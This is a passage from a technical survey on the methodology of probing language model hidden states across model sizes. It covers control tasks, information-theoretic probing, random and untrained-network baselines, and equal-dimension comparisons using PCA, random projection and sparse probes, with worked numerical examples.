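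The finding is correct, but it is less of a problem for comparing models than for comparing probes. A researcher comparing model sizes wants to know how easily one type of probe can memorize units from each model's hidden states, which should depend on the model. But a rise in control accuracy is hard to interpret, because it may come from greater width or from a larger model having learned to represent individual words more distinctly. In the second case, subtracting control accuracy removes part of what the model learned, so selectivity can understate the gain.

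The direction of the effect also depends on what "untrained" means. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, memorizing was easier on the untrained network than on trained ELMo, while Li and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the recurrent layers above them, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

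### The information-theoretic critique

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea that a good probe should be a weak one. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the hidden states $R$ and the labels $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label, in bits, before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, except by chance in a finite test set, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of $H(T \mid R)$. On this view, choosing a weaker probe because it is more selective only makes the estimate worse.

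Just as a deeper layer cannot add information about the input, hidden states cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If different texts also produce different hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information as the text. The hidden states of a small and a large model would then have the same mutual information with any label, and the question of which model "encodes" a concept would have no interesting answer.

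Higher probe accuracy in larger models means that information is easier to extract, so any explanation of the increase has to refer to a restricted class of probes. This restriction is also why the number of dimensions matters, since dimensionality would make no difference to an unrestricted probe with unlimited data.

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. A control function $c$ throws away part of the hidden state, for example everything except which word it belongs to. The gain from the full representation is

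$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on the hidden states averages a loss of 0.3 bits per label and a probe on word identity alone averages 0.5. The estimated gain from context is 0.2 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because discarding part of a representation cannot add information, but the estimate can be negative if the two probes are not equally good.

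Control functions are useful for studying any one model, but they correct for width only if the researcher chooses them to do so. If the control uses the text alone, as the word-count classifier of Choo and colleagues did, its score is the same for every model size, and the gain rises by the same amount as the probe's score. Probing each model's own input word vectors would be more informative. These vectors have the same width as the model's later hidden states, so the control probe has as many weights as the main probe at every model size.

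Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, argue that choosing probes by control task and by control function are more similar than they appear. They defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that is rich in knowledge and a probe that learns the task, and say that it also makes sense in information-theoretic terms. They then show that both methods involve the same error, apart from terms they treat as irrelevant. In their experiments, the two methods agreed closely on which probes were good.

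Their result concerns the choice of a probe for a given representation. Terms that do not affect that choice can still differ between a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one, so control tasks and control functions may rank model sizes differently despite their near-equivalence. A study that relies on either should report it for every model size. Control tasks, which assign random labels to recurring units, remain the more direct measure of how much memorization a wider hidden state allows.

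## Baselines from random and untrained networks

An untrained baseline runs the same probe, with the same labels, on a network of the same architecture and width whose weights are random. The network has learned nothing, so whatever the probe gets right comes from the text, the architecture and the number of dimensions. Running this baseline at every model size shows how much probe accuracy rises with size when the networks are untrained.

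### Why random weights keep the input readable

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, preserves information about its input text even with random weights. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so the token's vector remains part of the hidden state through the last layer. Attention in each layer also adds information from earlier tokens. When the random weights are small, attention gives all earlier tokens nearly equal shares, so the last token's hidden state holds something like a scrambled word count of the whole text. A wider state scrambles the count less, because the vectors for tens of thousands of possible words overlap less in 8,192 dimensions than in 896. Random nonlinear units also make some combinations of words linearly readable, as in the XOR example.

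Alain and Bengio saw this effect in an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits. Their probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the network's random layers.

A random network of equal width is an imperfect control for a trained network's dimensionality. The trained network's activations may vary mostly along a few directions, which would give a penalized probe fewer effective dimensions than it has on the random network.

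### Five baselines and what each one isolates

"Random baseline" can refer to several different controls. The table lists them roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | What the probe can use | What a trained model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random vector per word | Which word it is | The probe does more than memorize each word's label |
| The model's own trained word vectors | What training stored about each word by itself | Processing words in context helps |
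| Trained word vectors, randomly projected to width $d$ | The same knowledge, with as many probe weights as the model's hidden states allow | Extra dimensions on top of word knowledge are not enough |
| Full architecture, all weights random | Words and their neighbors, mixed by the architecture | Training helped somewhere |
| Full architecture, random layers, trained word vectors | Word knowledge mixed by the architecture | Training the layers helped |

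The ranking of baselines can change from task to task. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. The probe's $R^2$, the share of variation in the coordinates that it explained, was about 0.45 on the trained word vectors alone, but fell to about 0.38 at the last layer when those vectors were passed through random layers. The random layers obscured information already in the word vectors. It is therefore safest to run several baselines and compare the trained model with the best of them.

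When the label belongs to a whole statement, a word-vector baseline has to average over the statement's tokens instead of using only the last one, since a closing full stop has the same vector in every sentence. The random projection also needs a nonlinear step. Projecting 300-dimensional vectors linearly to 4,096 dimensions and then averaging them is the same as averaging first, so the hidden states still span only 300 dimensions. Replacing negative values with zero, or taking the largest value over the words instead of the average, gives the probe nonlinear features of the word vectors.

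The probe's training and test examples must also pass through the same random network. In their control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained the probe on random embeddings but tested it on real hidden states, and nothing a probe learns from unrelated vectors applies to those states.

### When the initialization scale makes a baseline too weak

Developers usually draw a network's initial weights from a bell curve centered on zero, and the curve's standard deviation $\sigma$ is called the initialization scale. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that a widely used software library defaults to $\sigma = 0.02$ for the architectures the paper examines. The paper's untrained networks keep the trained word vectors and vary $\sigma$ in the layers above them.

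The effect of a constant $\sigma$ depends on the network's width. In a simple attention layer with inputs of variance 1, the random scores that determine how much each token contributes have a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2 d$. At $\sigma = 0.02$ this is 0.36 for width 896 and 3.3 for width 8,192. Attention exponentiates the scores to get each token's share, so a token one standard deviation above average gets about 1.4 times the share of an average token in the narrow network and about 27 times in the wide one. As a result, the narrow network averages over the whole text, while the wide one picks out a few tokens at random. Making $\sigma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ would remove this difference.

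If the scale is too small, each layer adds almost nothing, and the last token's hidden state is nearly the same as that token's own vector. A probe that standardizes its inputs may still recover the faint traces of earlier words, but a probe with a fixed penalty on raw hidden states would miss them. The phase-diagram study also includes networks in which the gains, the multipliers on each dimension of a layer's input, are random with the same $\sigma$ instead of fixed at 1. Both kinds of network count as having random weights, but at $\sigma = 0.02$ the input to every layer would be about fifty times smaller in the networks with random gains.

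Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared two random baselines for Pythia models that set the scale of the weights differently. The first used the weights saved before training began. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. On the measures they studied, the second baseline resembled the trained models more closely than the first did, especially in large models. They suspect that training changes the size of the weights considerably. A baseline with the initial weights may therefore do worse than the trained model partly because its weights have the wrong scale.

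A fair comparison tunes the scale as carefully as the penalty, by trying several values at each model size and choosing on validation data.

### Recurrent networks and the number of labels

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) is the best-known early comparison. It tested trained recurrent networks of width 1,000 against untrained ones of the same design, using probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The probes were trained on part-of-speech tagging and on supertagging, which requires choosing among 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. Supertags are harder to guess from the word alone than part-of-speech tags because they depend on the structure of the sentence.

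They also varied the number of labeled sentences, from a full set of tens of thousands down to 1% of it. The table shows results for the best recurrent layer of the untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The simplest baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

| Task | Labels used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
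|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |
| Supertag | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 7.7 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 21.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the trained one at part-of-speech tagging, but with 1% of the labels it did worse than looking up each word's most frequent tag.

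Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labeled examples memorizes combinations of neighboring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away from a given hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one. Training had removed some information about the exact wording, so the trained network's lead on tagging could not come from better information about neighboring words. Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo also made word labels easier to memorize, which fits this account.

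The number of labels can even change whether the trained or untrained network scores higher. With all the labels, a probe on the first layer of an autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input, reached 91.8% accuracy on parts of speech, 2 points below the untrained network. With 1% of the labels, it was 5.6 points ahead. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need probe accuracy across the full range of label counts for both trained and untrained networks.

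### Random sentence encoders at growing widths

Zhang and Bowman kept the width fixed. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, varied it in networks that never learned anything beyond the word vectors they started from. Citing Cover's theorem, they built three random encoders that turn the 300-dimensional vectors of a sentence's words into one long vector:

- a random projection of each word vector, with the results pooled over the sentence
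- a random LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in both directions
- an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, scaled so that the influence of early words fades

A logistic regression then predicted labels from the sentence vector. The table gives its accuracy at two widths on two of the ten tasks: classifying questions by the type of answer they require, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. InferSent is a trained encoder of width 4,096, and Wieting and Kiela randomly projected its vectors to the larger width.

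| Encoder | Question type, 4,096 | Question type, 24,576 | Entailment, 4,096 | Entailment, 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 88.8% | 89.5% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| Random LSTM | 86.5% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Echo state network | 87.9% | 92.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| InferSent (trained) | 90.8% | 90.6% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

A bag of the original 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5% and 78.7%. All three random encoders did better, and their accuracy on ordinary held-out examples rose again at six times the width. This is direct evidence that adding dimensions can raise probe accuracy without any learning in the encoder. On question types, InferSent was 2 points ahead of the best random encoder at width 4,096 but 1.6 points behind at the larger width.

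The extra dimensions helped the random encoders because they carried new nonlinear functions of the words. Expanding InferSent to the same number of dimensions with a random linear projection added no new information and mostly made classification harder. Its accuracy hardly changed on these two tasks, and on a third, rating how related two sentences are, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.885 to 0.795.

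Wieting and Kiela also tested widths in between, from 512 upwards, and accuracy usually rose with width. On question types and two other tasks it still seemed to be rising at 24,576 dimensions, while on entailment the random projection appeared to overfit at the largest sizes. They concluded that an encoder should be compared with a random baseline of the same width.

Wieting and Kiela's results also show that tuning can strengthen a random baseline. The echo state network was the best random encoder on eight of the ten tasks at width 4,096, and they attributed its lead mainly to its having more adjustable settings. On average over the ten tasks, InferSent was only 1.7 points ahead of the best random encoder, and the gap would have been larger if that encoder had been poorly tuned.

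### Random transformers

The researchers behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turned the untrained baseline into a significance test. The title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show a response to emotional photographs. They draw $B$ random networks, run the same probe on each, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one})}{B+1}.$$

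With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is $1/101$, or just under 0.01.

A linear probe trained on BERT, a language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 sentences, its accuracy was far above chance at every layer. No layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks, although the later layers had a growing advantage over them. On part-of-speech tagging with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Accuracy above 50% on the film reviews was therefore not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a test on a small dataset has little power to detect a difference.

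*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a related control on larger models. It searched for individual hidden-state dimensions whose values indicate a feature, then repeated the search on networks with random weights. Scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 |
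| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 |

The random networks beat chance because similar word vectors remain similar after random projections. The paper attributes Mistral's higher random score to its smaller vocabulary. The three models come from different families and each has only one random version, so the differences in their random scores cannot show a trend with size. The method also reads a few dimensions at a time, so it has far less freedom than a linear probe.

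Training a random network's word vectors makes it much stronger. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only a transformer's input vectors and output weights, leaving its layers random. The model reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, including modular addition. When they trained only the output weights, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to a random network, it fell far short of perfect accuracy on all four. An untrained baseline should therefore take its word vectors from the original model, because training them on the probing task would teach the baseline that task.

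### What sparse autoencoders on random transformers say about probes

Heap and colleagues studied models from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these features will correspond to concepts. To evaluate each feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of it from examples of text that activate it, then used AUROC to measure how well the explanation identified other text that activates it.

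Trained and random networks often scored similarly. The gap between them was clear in the smallest model and narrower in the largest. Scores rose with model size in every version except one control, which gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector. This destroys even word identity, and the control scored near chance.

A standard interpretability score rose with model size even in networks that had learned nothing, so a rise with size is not by itself evidence of learning. This does not show that linear probes would do equally well on trained and random networks. The score measures whether a feature has a recognizable meaning, such as "fires on the word *table*", and a random network that preserves word identity supplies many such features. A probe for truth has to match particular labels, and word identity may not help with that at all. The dictionary was also 64 times the model's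 width, so larger models had larger dictionaries, which Heap and colleagues suspect made the features more specific and easier to explain. They do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Plotting the gap against width

For a comparison across sizes, the quantity to plot is the gap between the trained and untrained networks of the same width $d$:

$$G(d) = A_{\text{trained}}(d) - A_{\text{untrained}}(d),$$

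where $A$ is held-out accuracy. Both probes should get the same labels and the same search over layers and penalties. The untrained network's best layer may be much earlier than the trained one's, so the experimenter should choose each on its own validation scores. The table uses invented numbers for a narrow and a wide model.

| Pattern | Width | Trained | Untrained | Gap | Trained error ÷ untrained error |
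|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 896 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.75 |
| | 8,192 | 90% | 62% | 28 | 0.26 |
| Flat | 896 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.75 |
| | 8,192 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.67 |
| Shrinking | 896 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0.33 |
| | 8,192 | 98% | 85% | 13 | 0.13 |

If the gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks grows with model size, then accuracy in the trained networks rises by more than architecture and width provide without training. The extra increase must come from learning, or from some interaction between learning and width.

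When the gap between trained and untrained networks stays flat as models grow, both improve by the same number of points, so width alone could explain the whole rise. This doesn't prove that width is the cause, because a trained network may already compute the functions that extra random units would supply, in which case its improvement comes from something else.

A shrinking gap is the easiest to misread because, as with selectivity, the trained probe may be near its ceiling. In the example, the ratio of the trained model's errors to the baseline's falls from a third to an eighth while the gap narrows. Plentiful labels can also narrow the gap, as they did for Zhang and Bowman, by letting the probe memorize more from the untrained network. Plotting the error ratio alongside the gap and repeating the comparison with fewer labels help distinguish these cases from a real loss of advantage.

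Probe accuracy also varies from one random network to another. If the standard deviation across random draws is 2 points and the experimenter uses one draw per model size, this variation alone adds a standard error of 2.8 points when comparing the gap between trained and random networks at two sizes. Ten draws per size reduce it to 0.9 points.

Pythia is convenient for this test because its developers published the weights from before training as well as many later checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy at a fixed middle layer rises over pretraining at several Pythia sizes. The gap plot would show whether that rise is steeper in the larger models.

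The plot cannot isolate the effect of width on tasks that a random network cannot do at all. An untrained network has no information about which army Bruce Darnell served in, so on minimal pairs with new relations its probe should stay near 50% at every width. The gap then rises exactly as fast as raw accuracy and adds no information about width. The baseline would show that architecture and dimensions alone cannot solve the task, but extra dimensions could still make facts that a model *has* learned easier to read. Random layers on top of trained word vectors are a better baseline for these tasks because the vectors contain some learned knowledge. However, a larger model's word vectors may contain more of it, so subtracting this baseline could remove some of what the larger model learned.

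### Why each task needs its own baseline

Li and colleagues ran a linear probe for five tasks on GPT-2 and on a copy of the same width with random weights. The majority column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Majority | Random GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% | 50.7 |
| Type of phrase | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% | 28.6 |
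| Type of named entity | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% | 58.0 |
| Role in the sentence's event | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% | 29.4 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% | 2.9 |

Across tasks, the gap ranges from 3 to 58 points for one model and one type of probe. The tasks differ in how much single words determine the answer, how unbalanced the labels are, and how much a probe can improve on always guessing the majority label. A large gap on named entities therefore gives no reason to expect one on coreference, the last task in the table.

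Wieting and Kiela found that training helped least on tasks where recognizing words was enough. Probes identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 97.1% accuracy from the random projection, 93.5% from InferSent and 79.9% from SkipThought, another trained encoder. Training helped more in detecting whether two words had been swapped, which depends on word order. Accuracy was at chance (49.8%) for the random projection, 62.9% for the best random recurrent network and 69.4% for SkipThought.

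Even for a single task, the baseline depends heavily on how the experimenter builds it. The random network's part-of-speech accuracy was 93.8% for Zhang and Bowman and 38.8% for Li and colleagues, who used different text, networks and probes. Li and colleagues made one pass over the training data and used a linear probe with 768 dimensions, which has little room to memorize a large vocabulary. With 116,000 training sentences, a probe that recognized words should come near 90%, the accuracy of guessing each word's most frequent tag on Zhang and Bowman's data. When an untrained baseline falls so far below this, some of the trained network's advantage over it probably reflects a weak baseline.

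### Learning without abstraction

A trained network can beat every random baseline without learning an abstract concept, for example by storing more facts or representing a surface cue more sharply. In the place-coordinate experiment, trained Pythia-160M clearly beat the random layers by the last layers, so it had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors. But the probe was trained and tested on lists of place names, so the result does not show whether the model would represent location the same way in a story, a question or a negated sentence.

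To look for signs of abstraction, Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each autoencoder feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few words, even when their explanation scores were as good. This suggests that training produces features that depend less on particular words. But a very wide range is not evidence of a concept, since features also responded to many different words in the control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

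## Comparing models at equal dimension

An untrained baseline doesn't show whether a trained model's extra dimensions make learned information easier for a probe to read. An equal-dimension comparison tests this by giving the probe the same number of dimensions, $k$, from every model. An experimenter can reduce every hidden state to $k$ dimensions, limit the probe to $k$ chosen units, or widen the hidden states of the smaller models. Each method can favor one model size over another, so a result is more convincing if several methods produce it. Some models have the same width but differ in parameter count or training, so they can be compared without changing their hidden states.

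### Keeping the leading principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For an equal-dimension comparison, the experimenter takes these steps for each model:

1. Standardize the hidden states of the training texts, so that a few dimensions with very large values don't fill the leading components.
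2. Find the first $k$ principal directions of the training texts.
3. Project the training and test texts onto those same directions.
4. Fit a probe to the $k$ coordinates, with the penalty tuned separately for each model.

PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the direction that encodes the concept. Suppose a small model's hidden states have 50 directions of variance 4 that are unrelated to truth. Along one more direction, true statements average +1 and false ones −1, with a variance of 0.25 around each average. A probe on that direction alone would be right $\Phi(1/0.5) = 97.7\%$ of the time. But the direction's total variance is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, so PCA ranks it 51st, and a probe on the first 50 components is at chance.

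Now suppose the averages are +2 and −2 in a larger model and nothing else changes. The direction's variance becomes 4.25, so PCA ranks it first, and the probe is almost always right. Accuracy rises by about 2 points at full width but by 50 points at $k = 50$. PCA can also hide an improvement if the larger model adds many high-variance directions that push the concept's direction down the ranking.

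The same caution applies to Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2, which project hidden states onto the leading principal components and so amount to an equal-dimension comparison with a very small $k$. If true and false statements don't separate in a plot, truth is not among the main sources of variation in that model's hidden states, but the model may still represent it along a direction with less variance.

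### Predicting brain activity from 50 components

The most direct use of PCA to compare language models of different widths comes from neuroscience. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity through electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients who were listening to a 30-minute podcast. For each of 160 electrodes, they fitted a linear regression to predict the activity around each word from a language model's hidden state for that word. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on a part of the podcast not used to fit the regression.

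The models came from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters and widths from 768 to 8,192. The correlation rose with the logarithm of the parameter count up to about 7 billion parameters and then leveled off. To control for width, Hong and colleagues reduced every hidden state to 50 principal components and fitted an ordinary regression without a penalty. The correlation still rose logarithmically, though it was significantly lower for every model.

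This is good evidence that the rise does not depend on giving larger models more regression weights. At full width, the extra weights could have produced the rise, because each regression was trained on about 4,500 of the podcast's roughly 5,000 words, and the widest model has more dimensions than that. With 50 components, each regression had about 90 training words per weight. Hong and colleagues also argue that testing on unseen words with a penalized regression rules out a trivial effect of model complexity. That argument is weaker, because wider random networks can also predict better on unseen examples, as Wieting and Kiela's random encoders did.

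The principal components for the training and test segments were computed separately to avoid leaking information between them. Because a component's sign is arbitrary and its rank can change between samples, weights fitted to the training components may not suit the test components. This mismatch could explain some of the drop in correlation, and it could affect models of different sizes differently. Projecting the test words onto the training components avoids the problem without leaking information.

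Each electrode's score was also the best over 161 time lags and all layers of the model, which is 966 combinations for a 6-layer model and 12,880 for an 80-layer one. Picking the best of more combinations favors deeper models, and matching the dimensions does not remove this bias.

### Projecting at random

Unlike PCA, a random projection does not select for high-variance directions. The experimenter draws the entries of a $k \times d$ matrix from a normal distribution with variance $1/k$, multiplies every hidden state by the matrix, and fits the probe to the resulting $k$-dimensional vectors. Averaging the scores over several random matrices makes the result depend less on any single draw.

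The mathematical justification is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For any $n$ points and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map $f$ to $k$ dimensions such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

for every pair of points $u$ and $v$, as long as

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

A random matrix with a somewhat larger $k$ almost always has this property. The bound does not depend on the original width $d$, which makes it attractive for comparing models of different widths. At a tolerance of 20%, $k$ has to be about 1,750 for 2,000 statements and about 2,660 for 100,000. Both numbers exceed the width of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so at practical values of $k$ the guarantee is looser than 20%.

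Preserving squared distances to within 20% is also not enough to preserve a probe's accuracy. For example, if two classes have averages 3 apart and noise of variance 1 in each of 896 dimensions, the squared distance between two typical statements is about $2 \times 896 = 1{,}792$. A 20% tolerance then allows an error of 358, far more than the squared distance of 9 between the class averages.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate in this example. On average, the projection keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the squared distance between the classes, while the noise in each remaining dimension is as large as before. With unlimited labels, a probe on $k$ random dimensions therefore has accuracy

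$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the class separation at full width. The table compares a small model with width 896 and $s = 3$ to a large one with width 8,192 and $s = 4$.

| Dimensions kept | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65.6% | 57.0% |
| 256 | 78.9% | 63.8% |
| 896 | 93.3% | 74.6% |
| 8,192 | | 97.7% |

The large model is better at full width but worse at every $k$ the two models share, because its information about the label is spread over more dimensions and the projection discards most of it. The large model leads again when both models keep the same fraction of their dimensions. At a quarter, it scores 84.1% and the small model scores 77.3%.

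Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, and if most of the noise lies in a few dozen directions, a random projection to a few hundred dimensions loses little. But Lee and colleagues found that linear dimension grows almost as fast as width in Pythia, so wide models probably lose more. If a larger model keeps its lead after random projection, that is therefore strong evidence that the lead doesn't come from the number of dimensions the probe reads. If the lead disappears, the projection may have discarded something the model learned.

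### Limiting the probe to a few directions

An experimenter can also restrict the probe instead of changing the hidden states. For a task with many labels, such as the 45 part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang used, a linear probe has a weight matrix with one row per label. Limiting this matrix to rank $r$ restricts the probe's predictions to using $r$ directions of the hidden state.

Even with the rank limit, a probe on a wider model has more free parameters, because its directions are learned in a larger space. A rank-$r$ probe with $C$ labels on a model of width $d$ has $r(d + C - r)$ free parameters. For 45 tags and rank 10, that is 9,310 at width 896 and 82,270 at width 8,192. This roughly ninefold difference is nearly the same as without the limit.

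A yes-or-no probe has a single row of weights, so its rank is already 1 and a rank limit doesn't restrict it. Wu and Wei tried probes that pass the hidden state through 4, 16 or 64 dimensions before the final output. Across seven Qwen2.5 sizes and ten label counts, these stayed within two standard errors of the ordinary linear probe in 201 of 210 cases. This agreement is expected because two linear maps in a row with one output are equivalent to a single row of weights. It is therefore not evidence that the concept occupies few dimensions.

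A sparse probe imposes a stricter limit. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers that could use at most $k$ neurons, and varied $k$ to see how many a feature needed. Neurons are the units inside each layer that compute a weighted sum of the hidden state and apply a nonlinear function to it. Gurnee and colleagues chose neurons over the dimensions of the hidden state because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes it more likely to have a distinct meaning. But one could rotate the axes of the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes.

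Finding the best $k$ neurons among thousands is a hard search problem, so the procedure narrows them down in steps. It first discards neurons whose average activation barely differs between examples with and without the feature. It then trains a probe on the remaining neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats until $k$ are left. For small $k$, an optimization algorithm can instead find the provably best set. The final score comes from a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, evaluated on held-out data.

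Gurnee and colleagues applied this to more than 100 yes-or-no features, such as the language of a text, in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons. Some features acquired a dedicated neuron only in larger models and others split into finer features, while many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

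Each probe had the same number of weights at every model size, so the gain in accuracy cannot come from the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labelings. It could still come from choosing neurons from a larger pool. A layer has 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M and 16,384 in Pythia-6.9B. Suppose single-neuron accuracy on some feature is normally distributed in both models, with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The best neuron would then reach about 69% in the small model and 71% in the large one, even though the average neuron is equally accurate in both.

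Feature splitting can instead make a larger model look worse if the comparison uses a single value of $k$. A small model might have one neuron for French text where a large one has separate neurons for French nouns and French verbs. The large model's representation is finer, but its probe would miss half of the French words at $k = 1$ and catch up only at $k = 2$.

### Widening the smaller model

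An experimenter can also enlarge the small model's hidden states instead of shrinking the large model's. With random features, the experimenter multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix with as many rows as the large model's width, replaces negative values with zero, and probes the result. The nonlinear step is essential because a linear expansion adds no information and did not help Wieting and Kiela's trained encoder.

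This test is more informative when the widened small model matches the large model's probe accuracy than when it doesn't. A match shows that fixed nonlinear functions of the small model's hidden state are enough to explain the large model's lead. If a gap remains, the large model may have learned more, or the random functions may have been a poor substitute for whatever its extra dimensions compute. Random features would probably not have helped the Qwen2.5 models much on true and false statements, since Wu and Wei gained nothing by replacing their linear probe with a small nonlinear network.

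Joining the hidden states of several layers adds dimensions that the model computed itself. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) did this with image models and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The smaller model, ViT-S, is 384 dimensions wide, and the larger, ViT-B, is 768.

| Dimensions read | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
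| 384 | 76.1% | |
| 768 | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| 1,536 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| 2,304 | 77.0% | |

The larger model leads by 1.9 points when each probe uses one layer. The lead is 1.4 points when both probes use 768 dimensions and 1.2 when both use 1,536, so matching the dimensions removes about a third of it. ViT-S gains nothing between 1,536 and 2,304 dimensions, which suggests that more layers would not close the rest of the gap.

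Wu and Wei's all-layer probe provides a similar comparison for language models, in which the small model stayed far behind the large one even though its probe had many more weights. On the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe reads 21,504 dimensions, more than twice the 8,192 that the last-token probe reads on the 72B model. With a million labels, its error on true and false statements was 0.18, while the last-token probe's error was about 0.26 on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B model. Joining the layers therefore closed at most about 40% of the gap, and some of that gain came from reading every token.

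Each layer only adds to the state it received, so the joined dimensions overlap heavily, and ten layers of 896 dimensions give fewer than 8,960 independent ones. A fairer way to widen the small model would be to train it with a larger output. *VICReg* (2021) reports such an experiment on ImageNet, using widened versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 called Narrow ResNets. Accuracy rose from 73.2% for the standard network to 74.7% for the twofold version and 76.0% for the fourfold one. *VICReg* attributes the gain to the number of dimensions in the representation.

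These networks learned to use their extra dimensions during training, so the gain reflects both width and learning. Still, it shows that a larger output can raise a linear classifier's accuracy by almost 3 points in vision, more than joining layers did for ViT-S. The two networks and their training methods differ, so the size of the gap between the two gains means little.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

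The largest possible $k$ is the width of the narrowest model, which is 896 in the Qwen2.5 family. A sensible grid starts at 8 and doubles until it reaches that limit. Intrinsic dimension is a poor guide for choosing $k$, because hidden states span a linear subspace of much higher dimension, and a linear probe may need those extra dimensions.

Choosing the best $k$ for each model on validation data is useful for estimating the best achievable accuracy, but it would give the probes different numbers of dimensions again. Choosing one $k$ for all models because it works best for the smallest or largest favors that model. Njaradi and colleagues found that the best $k$ also depends on the number of labels.

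Reporting accuracy at every $k$ on the grid avoids having to choose one. If the larger model leads from the smallest $k$ upward, its advantage lies in a few directions and does not depend on width. If it leads only above a few hundred dimensions, the information the probe uses is spread across many directions, and the comparison does not show whether the model learned to spread it or the extra dimensions supplied it without learning. If the curves cross, a study that reports accuracy at only one $k$ could find either model ahead, depending on the value chosen.

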